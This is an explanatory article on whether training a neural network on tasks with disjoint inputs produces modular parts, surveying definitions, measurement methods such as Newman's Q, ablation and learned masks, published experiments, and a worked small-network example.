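# Do Separate Tasks Produce Separate Parts? Modularity in Trained Neural Networks

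## What does it mean for tasks to be disjoint and for a network to be modular?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses many simple units to turn a list of numbers into an answer. It learns to do this from examples instead of following hand-written rules. One network can learn several tasks. For example, one network's input might be a list of 2,000 numbers. The first thousand hold the brightness values of a small picture, and the last thousand hold the loudness of a short sound at different pitches and moments. Each input contains either a picture or a sound, never both, and the unused half of the list is all zeros. The network has to name the animal in the picture or the instrument in the sound.

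A natural guess is that training on such data produces two largely separate internal parts, one for pictures and one for sounds. The division would come from the data rather than from an engineer, because training on a picture gives no reason to change anything used only for sounds. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) proposes the same mechanism for large language models, the networks behind chatbots. According to the paper, training on Chinese text moves some of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) toward settings that help with Chinese and leaves those that serve English largely alone. Over billions of words, this produces units that concentrate on one language. The guess assumes that some units already belong to one task, but none do at the start of training.

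If a network divides by task, a researcher can study the part that handles sound without tracking what every unit does for pictures. An engineer might remove one capability, such as a dangerous one, and leave the rest intact. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, lists removing and replacing single modules among the basic operations that modular design allows in engineering. Someone who needs only one capability could also run only that part and save computation, but separate functions alone are not enough for this. In the language models that Armstrong and colleagues examined, the units that favour one language are scattered among all the others. Every block of 128 neighbouring units contained some of them, so a standard compression method that works block by block could not take advantage of the separation.

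### How a network learns

The units between a network's input and output are called hidden units. Each one multiplies every number it receives by the weight of that connection, then adds up the results and a constant. Many networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit with a ReLU can therefore output zero for a whole class of inputs.

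Training usually means gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, called the loss L, and calculates for each weight w how L would change if w grew slightly. It then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.

Engineers often add a penalty on the weights to the loss. Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength, while a sparsity penalty typically adds λ times the sum of their absolute values. Weight decay pulls a weight w toward zero with force 2λw, which fades as the weight shrinks, so small weights tend to stay small without vanishing. The absolute-value penalty pulls with force λ at any size, so weights that contribute little end up at zero. A zero weight amounts to a missing connection, which is why sparsity penalties come up often in work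 on modularity.

### When tasks are disjoint

Here, a task is a distribution over inputs together with a rule for the right answer. Its support is the set of inputs the network can receive from it. Two tasks have disjoint supports when no input belongs to both. A block-structured distribution is training data made up of several tasks whose supports are disjoint or nearly disjoint. The name comes from how the data look in a table with one row per example and one column per input number. When the rows are sorted by task, the picture-and-sound data fill two blocks on the diagonal, with zeros everywhere else.

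That table fits only some of the cases people call disjoint tasks. In the picture-and-sound network, a picture has the form (u, 0) and a sound the form (0, v), so the two tasks use different input coordinates and different connections into the first hidden layer. The tasks are disjoint only if pictures and sounds arrive separately. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, gave each half of a network its own handwritten digit, but both digits arrived at once, so every input belonged to both sub-tasks. A film with a soundtrack would likewise belong to both tasks.

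Tasks can also occupy different regions of one input space. For example, handwritten digits and letters can share a single grid of pixels, so that both tasks use every pixel and only the combinations of values differ. No picture of a 7 is also a picture of a K, though a zero and a capital O may be the same picture, in which case the supports overlap. The picture-and-sound data can be put into this form by blending all 2,000 numbers with a fixed, reversible formula before they reach the network. The supports stay disjoint, but each input number now carries information for both tasks. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) makes a similar distinction for independent factors that arrive together. The network only has to find separate solutions when the inputs are unmixed, but it also has to recover the factors when they are mixed.

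Finally, two tasks may use the same inputs plus a cue that marks which task applies. For example, a network might receive a digit and a pair of numbers, where (1, 0) means "is it odd?" and (0, 1) means "is it larger than four?". The supports are technically disjoint, because no complete input, cue included, occurs in both tasks. But the inputs differ only in the cue, so results from cued tasks are only weak evidence about tasks with very different inputs, such as pictures and sounds.

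*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses "disjoint" in another sense, calling two tasks disjoint because they share no computation. One task requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires reporting which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. Tasks with different inputs can still share computation. For example, sorting English reviews into favourable and unfavourable takes much the same computation as sorting Chinese ones. Below, "disjoint" always refers to inputs.

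### Disjoint by degree

Real data rarely meet the strict condition, and for text it is unclear what the condition should be. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If an input is the whole string of tokens, nearly any two bodies of text are disjoint, because a biology question almost never matches a physics question word for word. Counting the tokens they share is more informative. Each token has its own weights in the model's first layer, so two bodies of text with no tokens in common resemble the two halves of the picture-and-sound input.

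By that standard, Armstrong and colleagues consider English and Chinese close to disjoint and biology and physics far from it. Questions about cellular respiration and differential equations are both written in English, with similar sentence structure and much of the same academic vocabulary. This comparison is plausible, but they did not check it by counting tokens.

Measured token overlap between languages depends a great deal on the counting method. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, split English and Chinese web text with the same tokenizer. Of the 84,143 different tokens in the two collections, 57,102 (68%) occurred in both, and these made up 71% of running Chinese text. These figures are high partly because a token counts as shared if it appears even once in each collection, and web text contains many stray foreign words. A common Chinese character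 that appears on one English page therefore adds all its Chinese occurrences to the 71%. Kallini and colleagues also sorted 25,197 of the shared tokens by meaning, using a procedure that draws 100 occurrences of each token from each language. Those tokens made up only about 28% of running Chinese text. Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, weight overlap by frequency and correct for rare tokens and for passages that switch language. They expected little overlap between languages with different scripts, though Chinese was not among the eight languages they studied.

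Two kinds of English can look very different if we count only their frequent words. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan et al., 2020) compared the vocabularies of several kinds of English text. *Recognising Biomedical Names* (2021) reports figures from that work, based on the 10,000 most frequent words of each kind. Biomedical papers overlapped by 27.3% with the general text behind the language model RoBERTa, and computer science papers by 19.2%. Likewise, the claim that English and Chinese share few tokens is reasonable if we count only tokens that are common in both languages, but false if we count every token that occurs in them.

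Researchers can also make the supports of two languages exactly disjoint at the level of tokens. In one condition, Kallini and colleagues added the vocabulary size, N, to the number of every token in the second language, so that token 500 became token N + 500. The text stayed the same, but the two languages no longer shared any tokens.

### Three senses of "modular"

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) compare modularity to beauty in art, because everyone thinks it important but nobody can say exactly what it is. Salatiello gives the usual general definition, that a modular system consists of subsystems connected strongly within themselves and weakly to each other. These subsystems typically also specialise, and they can mostly work alone. A neural network can have some of these properties without the others, so the properties need separate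 names.

A network is structurally modular if its units divide into groups with dense connections within each group and sparse connections between groups. A researcher can measure this from the weights without running the network.

Functional modularity is the division of a network into parts whose removal harms one task and spares the others. Researchers test for it by ablation, which means switching off or replacing a part to see what fails. The most convincing result is a double dissociation, where ablating part A harms performance on pictures but not sounds, and ablating part B does the reverse. Saha and colleagues adopt this criterion from neuroscience and stress that the parts can be subspaces, meaning sets of directions in a layer's activity, rather than sets of units. For example, two units might store information about pictures in the sum of their activities and information about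 sounds in the difference. Both units then take part in both tasks, but a researcher can still erase the sum and keep the difference.

Informational modularity has no settled definition. Here it means the division of a network into parts whose activity carries information about their own task and little about the others. When tasks take turns, a part's activity may still indicate which task is active. For example, a picture unit that is silent during every sound indicates that a sound is playing, but its activity must not indicate which sound.

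The informational sense has a precursor in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which listed nine features of mental modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes one of these, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. An encapsulated system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads that point in different directions look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, because the measurement does not reach the system that produces the impression. Fodor listed domain specificity, the narrowness of the range of questions a system handles, as a separate feature. Béna and Goodman apply encapsulation to networks as restricted access to information outside a module's own state. Informational modularity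 as used here is a weaker requirement than Fodor's, since it concerns the information a part's activity carries and does not restrict what the part could have accessed.

A network can be modular in one of the three senses but not in another. Suppose the picture-and-sound network has 100 hidden units in two groups of 50, with no connections between the groups, and each group receives the whole input and contributes to every answer. Its structure is fully modular, but training may still leave each group doing half of the picture work and half of the sound work. Ablating either group would then harm both tasks.

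Ablation can find a clean double dissociation even in a fully connected network, where the wiring shows no groups. Suppose the first fifty hidden units have useful weights from the picture side and strongly negative weights from the sound side, while the other fifty have useful weights from the sound side and strongly negative weights from the picture side. Loudness is never below zero, so every sound drives the sums of the first fifty units below zero, and the ReLU outputs zero.

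Suppose the first fifty units also responded to sounds, but the output layer did not use those responses when naming an instrument. Removing these units would still harm only performance on pictures, yet anyone who recorded their activity could tell a violin from a drum. The network would have functional separation without informational separation. The reverse would occur if fifty units responded only to pictures and fifty only to sounds, but the output layer used none of them and relied on other units that handled both tasks. The two groups would then carry separate information, but removing either would not change the output.

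Trained networks show such mismatches too. In the 2021 experiment, Béna and Goodman joined two densely connected groups of 100 units, each of which received its own digit. They found little or no specialisation when about 18% of the possible connections between the groups were present, a figure derived from their formula for structural modularity. On two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of those connections were present. In the 2025 experiments, specialisation was stronger when one group received digits and the other received letters, and they expect the same of sight and sound. This gives some support to the guess about pictures and sounds, but the result is partly due to the wiring, which delivered each input to its own group from the start.

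Armstrong and colleagues found that a language model's activity can contain information about a question's subject even when its units don't divide the work by subject. A simple classifier could tell from a model's activity which of four academic subject areas a question came from, with over 85% accuracy. But none of the 939,008 units had more than 60% of its activity in a single area, and silencing the units that were more active for one area did at most 2.4 times as much damage in that area as in the others. Being able to identify the subject from overall activity is therefore poor evidence of a module. The failure to find modules may be partly due to the method used. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects units by their contribution to the answer and reports separable sets of units for four cognitive domains.

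## How is modularity measured?

A researcher's choice of method can determine whether a network appears to have modules. Some methods use only the weights. Others record the units' activity on real inputs, and the most demanding ones damage the network and measure which tasks it then performs worse. Weight-based methods require the least work, but they are the least direct way to learn what most people want to know, which is whether one task depends on a part that another task doesn't need.

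### Groups in the wiring

The best-known score for structural modularity is Q, which Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman developed for graphs, meaning sets of points joined by edges. Q takes a proposed division into groups and compares the connections inside the groups with what chance would put there:

Q = Σ (e_c − a_c²), summed over the groups c

Here e_c is the fraction of all edges inside group c, and a_c is the fraction of all edge ends at points in group c. If edge ends were paired at random, a fraction a_c² of the edges would fall inside the group.

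For example, suppose six points form two triangles, and one extra edge joins a corner of one triangle to a corner of the other. The graph has seven edges and fourteen edge ends. If each triangle is a group, each group contains three of the seven edges and seven of the fourteen ends. Then Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 5/14, or about 0.36. Moving one of the two joined corners into the other group lowers Q to about 0.12, and putting all six points in a single group gives zero. The modularity of a graph is the highest Q that any division achieves. Checking every division of a large graph takes too long, so researchers use approximate searches.

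In a neural network the points are units, and each edge counts in proportion to the size of its weight. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses the normalised cut, a measure closely related to Q. It divides the connection weight leaving each group by the total connection weight of the group's units, then adds up the results. Lower scores mean clearer groups, and the two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Any uneven set of weights will form groups to some extent, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and scored the shuffled copies.

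The researchers trained five networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to recognise handwritten digits, removed 90% of the weights in the last phase of training, and divided each network into 12 groups. The trained networks scored 8.88 on average and their shuffled copies 9.18, and each trained network scored lower than all 50 of its copies. Dividing the score by the number of groups gives roughly the share of a group's connection weight that crosses its boundary. That share is 74% in the trained networks and 77% in the shuffled copies, so the difference is statistically real, but the groups are far from being separate parts.

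Similar groups also appear in networks trained on a task with no meaningful subtasks. Filan and colleagues trained networks to memorise 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. Each of the ten networks trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was more clusterable than any of its shuffled copies. Networks that failed to learn their random labels did not show this effect. Groups in the weights are therefore poor evidence that a network has split its task into parts.

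The same paper tests more directly whether different kinds of input produce different regions. The researchers mixed the digits with images of vertical lines, where the task was to count the lines. If the network had formed one region for digits and another for lines, the mixture should have produced clearer groups than either dataset alone. Without dropout, networks scored 8.88 on digits, 7.36 on lines, and in between on the mixture (7.96 or 8.26, depending on whether the two kinds of image shared answer labels). This is only weak evidence against the guess about disjoint tasks, because both kinds of image used the same pixels and the line images were very artificial.

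Measuring modularity from weights can also hide a division that exists. The graph leaves out the constant that each unit adds to its sum, even though that constant can keep a ReLU at zero for every input. The graph also uses the absolute value of each weight, so in the earlier example of a fully connected network with a clean double dissociation, the strong negative weights that silenced the picture units would count as strong links between sounds and picture units. The sizes of the weights are also partly arbitrary, because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights changes the graph but none of the network's answers.

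Weight decay also sometimes gave networks a score near zero, apparently because a few units had become disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks because the score did not reflect how most of the network was organised.

### Groups of units that behave alike

Clustering needs a number for each pair of units, which can be the weight between them or a measure of how similar they are in what they do. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) used similarity in *Clustering units in neural networks*. Their upstream measures call two units similar if their activities rise and fall together across inputs, or if they are sensitive to the same input pixels. Their downstream measures call two units similar if they affect the same outputs, or if the effect of one on the loss depends on the activity of the other. The researchers then searched for the grouping with the highest Q.

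Two units can be similar upstream but different downstream. For example, two units in the picture-and-sound network might both respond to fur, while one raises the score for "cat" and the other raises the score for "dog". In more than 300 networks trained on handwritten digits, Lange and colleagues found that upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belong together, and so did downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groupings had little in common. A cluster of units that respond to the same inputs may therefore not serve the same output. However, digit recognition may have no natural modules, and the two kinds of grouping might agree better on tasks that have them.

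Dropout raised Q, although Lange and colleagues expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. In their first set of networks, it raised Q more than weight decay or a sparsity penalty did. Q rose because units within a cluster became near-copies of each other. Near-copies form tight clusters, which raise Q even though the network has not divided its work into separate parts. Q's chance baseline is also questionable here, because it comes from graphs with random connections and may not suit a table of similarities between units.

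### Information between parts

Another option is to measure how much information parts share. Mutual information does this in bits:

I(B;C) = Σ p(b,c) · log₂ [ p(b,c) / (p(b) · p(c)) ], summed over all values b and c

The mutual information between two parts of a network is zero if their signals are independent. Two units that are active on the same half of the inputs, and inactive on the other half, share one bit. A score based on mutual information between parts could replace the modularity score Q, and would depend on the network's signals rather than its wiring.

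The simplest measure of shared information, the mutual information between two parts' activity across all inputs, gives the wrong answer for disjoint tasks. Suppose half of the inputs are pictures and half are sounds, and the network has two unconnected parts, each inactive during the other's task. Either part's activity reveals which task is under way, so the parts share exactly one bit even though nothing passes between them. Measuring within each task removes that bit, but unconnected parts still share information whenever one property of the input affects both. For example, rain affects both the picture and the soundtrack of a film.

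Subtracting everything that the input explains does not solve this. The activity of every unit in an ordinary feed-forward network follows completely from the input, so nothing would be left even if one part relied heavily on another. A better idea is to intervene. The researcher sets part B to values that it often takes, but picks them without regard to the current input, and then measures how strongly part C responds:

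I(B→C) = Σ p(b) · p(c | do(b)) · log₂ [ p(c | do(b)) / p(c) ]

The term do(b) means the researcher forced B to take the value b. A network would count as modular if some division of it into parts has much less exchange between the parts than the average division.

This is only a proposed measure so far, and it would take a daunting amount of computation. Even if we sort each unit's activity into just ten levels, a part with 50 units has 10⁵⁰ possible states, so no dataset could sample more than a tiny fraction of them. There are also about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split 100 units into two parts.

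A more practical measure compares single units with known variables in the data. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, call it conditional information-theoretic modularity, or CInfoM. For each unit and each variable, they calculate how much information the unit's activity carries about that variable once all the other variables are known. They divide this by the uncertainty that remains about the variable, which gives a number C between 0 and 1. For each unit, they then divide its largest C by the sum of its C values. If m is the average of these shares over all units and n is the number of variables,

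CInfoM = (m − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

A network in which every unit carries information about only one variable scores 1, and a network in which every unit is equally informative about all of them scores 0. With two variables, a unit with C values of 0.6 and 0.2 has a share of 0.75. If every unit had that share, CInfoM would be 0.5.

The condition that the other variables are known matters when variables are correlated. If most red objects in a dataset are round, a unit that responds only to colour also carries some information about shape. Comparing only objects of the same colour removes that information. The condition also removes the stray bit in the picture-and-sound network. If we record the instrument for every picture as "none" and the animal for every sound as "none", a picture unit that is silent during all sounds gets a C of exactly zero for instruments.

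To estimate these quantities, Dorrell and colleagues use only variables with a limited set of values and examine one unit at a time, which keeps the number of states manageable. Because it examines units singly, CInfoM cannot detect modules spread over combinations of units. It also measures what information a unit's activity carries, not whether the network uses that information.

### Removing parts

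A researcher has to remove a part to find out whether a task depends on it. Saha and colleagues did this in ten recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at every time step. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a cue indicated which one to judge. The intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on both judgements. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost when the researchers removed the part they had identified for motion or the one for colour.

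| Part removed | Loss on motion | Loss on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Motion part | 36.4 | 3.6 |
| Colour part | 2.6 | 31.4 |

Each judgement has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. Without the motion part, the networks fell to 50.8% on motion but still scored 83.6% on colour. Taken alone, this row might only mean that motion is the more fragile task and suffers from any damage. The other row rules this out, because there colour accuracy collapses while motion accuracy barely changes. Together, the two rows show a double dissociation.

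Saha and colleagues summarise such a table in a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two side effects, or zero if the result is negative. Here that is 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or about 0.28 on a scale that ends at 1. When they removed everything outside the two parts, performance on both judgements fell by about 15 points, so the networks had shared parts as well as separate ones. Work on large language models uses larger versions of the same table, with a row for each domain's units and a column for each domain's questions.

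Ablation can also miss modules. If a network has two copies of a function, removing only one may change nothing. This is a practical concern because dropout produces near-copies. Setting units to zero can also put the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which may harm performance on tasks that do not need those units.

### Learning which weights a task needs

The ablation table requires the researcher to have candidate parts already. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) find them by training. They freeze a trained network and give every weight a switch that either keeps or removes it. They then train the probability that each switch is on, using examples from only one subtask. This training favors high performance on the subtask and penalizes switches for being on, which pushes them off wherever the subtask does not need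 the weight. The switches that stay on form a mask, which picks out a smaller network that can do the subtask. The switches cannot rescale weights to build a new solution.

The method masks weights rather than units because two tasks can use the same unit through different connections. Csordás and colleagues use the masks to test whether the network specialises, using different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses weights when it has to perform the same function in two places.

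To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and keep the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and a cue indicated which one to perform. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so the networks specialised to some degree. When the feed-forward network kept only the weights for one operation, it tended to perform that operation whatever the cue was.

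The test for reuse is more relevant to disjoint tasks. A network had to add one pair of numbers, a and b, and another pair, c and d. Each pair had its own input and output units. The feed-forward network received only one pair at a time, with zeros in place of the other, as in the picture-and-sound data. But both tasks were addition, with numbers from the same range, so one adder would be enough for both. The table shows the feed-forward network's accuracy, where guessing would give about 1%.

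| Weights | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the first pair's mask | 100% | 1% |
| All except the first pair's mask | 20% | 94% |
| Only those in the second pair's mask | 1% | 100% |
| All except the second pair's mask | 92% | 21% |

The convincing evidence is in the rows where a mask is removed. Training selected the first pair's mask for its performance on the first pair, and nothing protected performance on the second. Yet without those weights the network still added the second pair correctly 94% of the time, so it had learned addition twice, in two nearly separate sets of weights.

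This strongly supports the guess that tasks with separate inputs get separate parts, but the tasks also had separate outputs, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. The pairs apparently didn't have to take turns, since a recurrent network that received both at once separated them even more cleanly. It scored 2% on the pair whose weights were missing and at least 99% on the other. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on whether the tasks are alike. They suggest that sending two data streams through one adder is hard to learn because the same weights have to both route and transform the data.

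A third experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a network on a series of tasks and froze the weights that each task used. Each task shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new fixed order. The network could have reused its old weights by learning a new first layer to undo each shuffle. It mostly used new weights while it had free ones, and shared more only when its capacity ran out.

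### Parts that are not made of units

Masks look for groups of whole weights, and the other methods look for groups of whole units. Saha and colleagues argue that a network can fail such tests and still be modular. They define three levels of functional modularity, each including the one before.

At the unit level, each task has its own set of units. At the orthogonal level, each task has its own set of directions, and the two sets are at right angles, like the sum and the difference of two units' activities. At the linear level, the directions don't have to be at right angles. Suppose task A changes only unit 1's activity, while task B changes the activities of units 1 and 2 by equal amounts. No rotation puts these two signals on separate axes, but subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 leaves only A's signal, and unit 2 has only B's.

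The researchers multiply a layer's activity h by a matrix T and divide the result into three blocks, one for each task and one for everything else. At the unit level T may only reorder the units, at the orthogonal level it may rotate them, and at the linear level it may be any invertible matrix, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions. They train T so that a simple readout of each task's block produces the right answers for that task. To test the result, they run 500 new trials for each task, and at every time step they set one block to zero, convert the activity back with the inverse of T, and let the network continue.

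Their main experiment uses a type of recurrent network that Yang and colleagues introduced, with 256 units and 11 small cognitive tasks. Some of the networks used softplus units, a smoothed version of the ReLU whose output never falls below zero. The others used tanh units, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. The researchers compared the opposite-direction and stronger-stimulus tasks described earlier, which share no computation.

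They first measured selectivity by comparing how much each unit's activity varied in the two tasks. In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied mainly in one task, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. They then calculated the double dissociation index.

| Level | Softplus units | Tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

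The tanh networks have no modules by the unit-level test. That test assigned units by their selectivity, and searching for a better assignment raised the index only to 0.08. The same networks show a clear double dissociation when the test uses subspaces instead of individual units. The type of unit therefore affects whether modules line up with units, even when the tasks are the same. These tasks used shared inputs plus a cue, so the result is more relevant to measuring modularity than to the effects of disjoint inputs.

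In the motion-and-colour networks, which also had tanh units, the index stayed near zero for units and for orthogonal subspaces. It reached 0.28 only with general linear subspaces of about 15 directions for each judgement.

Saha and colleagues report the same pattern in large pretrained models. In the vision model Swin-Base, they looked for one subspace for an image's content and another for its artistic style. They took an image's nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its style. The style subspace contained about 1.1 times as many of these matches as the content subspace when both consisted of whole units, 7 times as many with orthogonal subspaces and 16 times as many with general linear ones. Grammar and meaning separated similarly in small language models. But these tests measure which images or sentences lie close together, and the researchers did not remove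 a subspace and check what the model could no longer do. The results show that the information is separate, which is weaker evidence than a double dissociation.

### Could a flexible search find modules anywhere?

The linear level gives the search a lot of freedom, since T contains 65,536 adjustable numbers for 256 units. A reversible matrix can separate two almost identical signals by stretching some directions enormously. One could therefore suspect that the search creates the modules it reports.

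Saha and colleagues ran several controls, some more convincing than others. In each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, they tried 100 random matrices with exactly the same amounts of stretching as the learned matrix. The index averaged 0.0009 for the random matrices and 0.26 for the learned ones. Stretching alone is therefore not enough to produce a high index, but this is an easy test to pass, since a random direction is unlikely to pick out anything useful. The researchers also repeated the search after shuffling the correct answers and got an index of 0.01, so the search evidently does not create a dissociation out of noise.

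The better evidence that the search doesn't produce modules for just any two tasks comes from real tasks on which it fails. Besides the pair with no shared computation, the researchers tested the stronger-stimulus task against two variants, one with a delay between the stimuli and one with distracting stimuli that the network had to ignore. Both variants need the same comparison as the original task, and the index for these pairs never rose above 0.052 at any subspace size or stretching limit they tried. In a vision model, the method also failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, as we should expect, since the content determines the category.

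Some doubts remain about the headline figures. The researchers ran the random-matrix and shuffled-answer tests on the motion-and-colour networks but not on those that scored 0.37 and 0.47. The linear scores of 0.47 and 0.70 match the best results over all settings. During the search, the program also kept whichever version of T did best on a rough approximation of the index, which favoured high scores even though the final test used new trials. These choices probably inflate the numbers somewhat, but they would not explain why one pair of tasks separates and the others stay near zero.

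### Comparing with chance

Removing any large group of units damages a network, so the damage from removing a supposed module means little without a comparison. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used weights or correlations in activity to find clusters of units in image-recognition networks. They then removed each cluster and compared the damage with that from removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

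More clusters than expected were unusually important to overall accuracy, although in several networks the typical cluster was no more important than a random group. However, the damage to accuracy was not concentrated on particular classes of image. Hod and colleagues measured the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit classes, and the average gap was smaller for clusters than for random groups in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method. Without the random groups for comparison, a researcher could easily have mistaken some unevenness between classes for specialisation.

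Csordás and colleagues found class-specific weights in image-recognition networks. They trained a mask on nine of ten classes, and accuracy on the missing class fell sharply. This is compatible with the result for clusters, because they searched for such weights directly rather than trying to infer them from the wiring. But the mask was trained to preserve accuracy on the other nine classes, so the network's continued accuracy on them is not independent evidence.

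Overlap also needs to be compared with chance. If two tasks each use a random 10% of the weights, about 10% of one task's weights will also belong to the other, and the shared weights will be only about 5% of all the weights that either task uses. If each task uses a random 70%, the same calculation gives 54%. Chance alone can therefore produce an overlap low enough to look like separation or high enough to look like heavy sharing.

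A difference in size between the two sets of weights also distorts the figure. In the arithmetic experiment, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if it had used all of addition's weights, the overlap would have been only 26% of the combined total. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the overlap by the size of the smaller set, which would give 100% in that case. They rely mainly on the effects of removing weights.

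Finally, a network may not depend on the activity from which a task can be read. The subject classifier of Armstrong and colleagues was one example, and the motion-and-colour networks are a clearer one. Saha and colleagues found the single direction in activity that best predicted the strength of the motion, and did the same for colour. Each direction accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in its variable, and the two were almost at right angles, so they looked like two separate modules. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

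## What does disjointness alone do to a network in training?

Training on a picture doesn't change the weights that only sounds use, so we might expect each task to gradually develop its own parts. Sharing weights also looks risky, because a step that lowers the error on pictures may raise it on sounds. Researchers call this interference. It can also happen when the weights don't change, if activity that serves one task disturbs the answer to another.

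This argument holds for many of the weights, but it doesn't imply that the tasks will use different units. A network small enough to work out by hand shows why.

### Two tasks and one hidden layer

Suppose inputs from task 1 have the form (x₁, 0) and inputs from task 2 the form (0, x₂). Hidden unit k has input weights a_k and b_k and no added constant, so its output is

h_k = ReLU(a_k·x₁ + b_k·x₂)

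Each task has its own output, called a head. Head 1 computes y₁ = Σ u_k·h_k and head 2 computes y₂ = Σ v_k·h_k. The training program scores each head only on its own task's inputs.

On task 1, x₂ is zero, so y₁ = Σ u_k·ReLU(a_k·x₁). Neither b_k nor v_k appears in this formula. Changing b_k does nothing because it multiplies zero, and changing v_k affects only head 2, which has no score on this input. Both gradients are exactly zero. The same holds for a_k and u_k on task 2, so the total loss splits in two:

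L = L₁(a, u) + L₂(b, v)

Plain gradient descent then trains task 1's weights as it would if task 2 did not exist. From the first step, every weight serves exactly one task.

This loss gives training no reason to favor separate units over shared ones for the two tasks. Suppose task 1 relies on units 1 to 50 and task 2 on units 51 to 100. If we swap the pairs (b_k, v_k) of the lower fifty units with those of the upper fifty, both tasks rely on units 1 to 50, yet each head gives the same answers as before. Weight decay and the sparsity penalty also stay the same, because they add up the same numbers in a different order.

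That leaves the overlap to chance. If x₁ is a single positive number, a unit whose a_k starts out negative outputs zero for every task 1 input. Task 1 then gives it no gradient, so it stays off for that task. With random starting weights, about half the units are off for task 1 and, independently, about half are off for task 2. About a quarter of the units therefore serve both tasks, a quarter serve only task 1, a quarter only task 2, and a quarter neither.

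If two tasks each use exactly 50 of 100 units, picked at random, they will usually share between 20 and 30. The chance that they share none is about 1 in 10²⁹. When x₁ is a picture instead of one number, few units stay off for every input, so the overlap may be larger.

In this network, a mask over weights would show complete separation, but ablating task 1's units would also remove about half of task 2's, so there would be no clean double dissociation. Csordás and colleagues found two nearly separate sets of weights in a network that adds two pairs of numbers. Some of that separation is guaranteed, because each pair has its own inputs and outputs, and the weights attached to them can serve only that pair. Only the weights between hidden layers can show whether the network learned addition twice.

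### When leaked activity counts as an error

The tie holds only if the training program ignores each head's output during the other task. Suppose instead that the program scores both heads on every input, and that each head's target is zero on inputs from the other task.

For example, suppose the right answer is 2x₁ on task 1 and 3x₂ on task 2, with positive inputs. A single shared unit with a = b = 1, u = 2 and v = 3 solves both tasks under the old scoring. Under the new scoring, the input x₂ = 1 makes the unit output 1, so head 1 outputs 2 instead of 0, a squared error of 4. The input x₁ = 1 makes head 2 output 3 instead of 0, a squared error of 9. Training on task 2 now pushes u below 2, which makes head 1's answers on task 1 wrong.

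Two units are enough to remove the error, and they can do so in more than one way.

| Solution | Unit | a | b | u | v | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Cancellation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 14 |

In the cancellation solution, unit 1 still responds to both tasks. On task 2, it sends 2 to head 1 and unit 2 sends −2, so the two cancel. The tasks can therefore share units and still meet the zero-output requirement, but each head must read a direction in which the other task produces no activity. This means the tasks are separated into subspaces.

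Weight decay now favors separate units, because cancelling unit 1's unwanted response to task 2 takes extra weights. The total penalty is 20 for the cancellation solution and 15 for separate units. Rescaling each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to minimize the penalty lowers these totals to about 12.9 and 10, so separate units still have the lower penalty. The penalty also falls steadily as the unwanted response shrinks, so weight decay keeps reducing the response until it is gone.

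Many real networks face a version of this demand. If the picture-and-sound network picks its answer from a single list containing "cat", "dog", "violin" and "drum", any probability it gives to "violin" when it is shown a picture increases its training loss. The demand is weaker than in the example, since "violin" only has to score well below the right answer.

### When units are scarce or carry a charge

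A shortage of units, by contrast, encourages sharing. If each task needs 60 units and the layer has 100, at least 20 units must serve both. Even when the tasks need fewer, splitting the layer evenly gives each task only 50 units, while sharing it gives each task all 100, and this extra width carries no penalty when the heads are scored separately.

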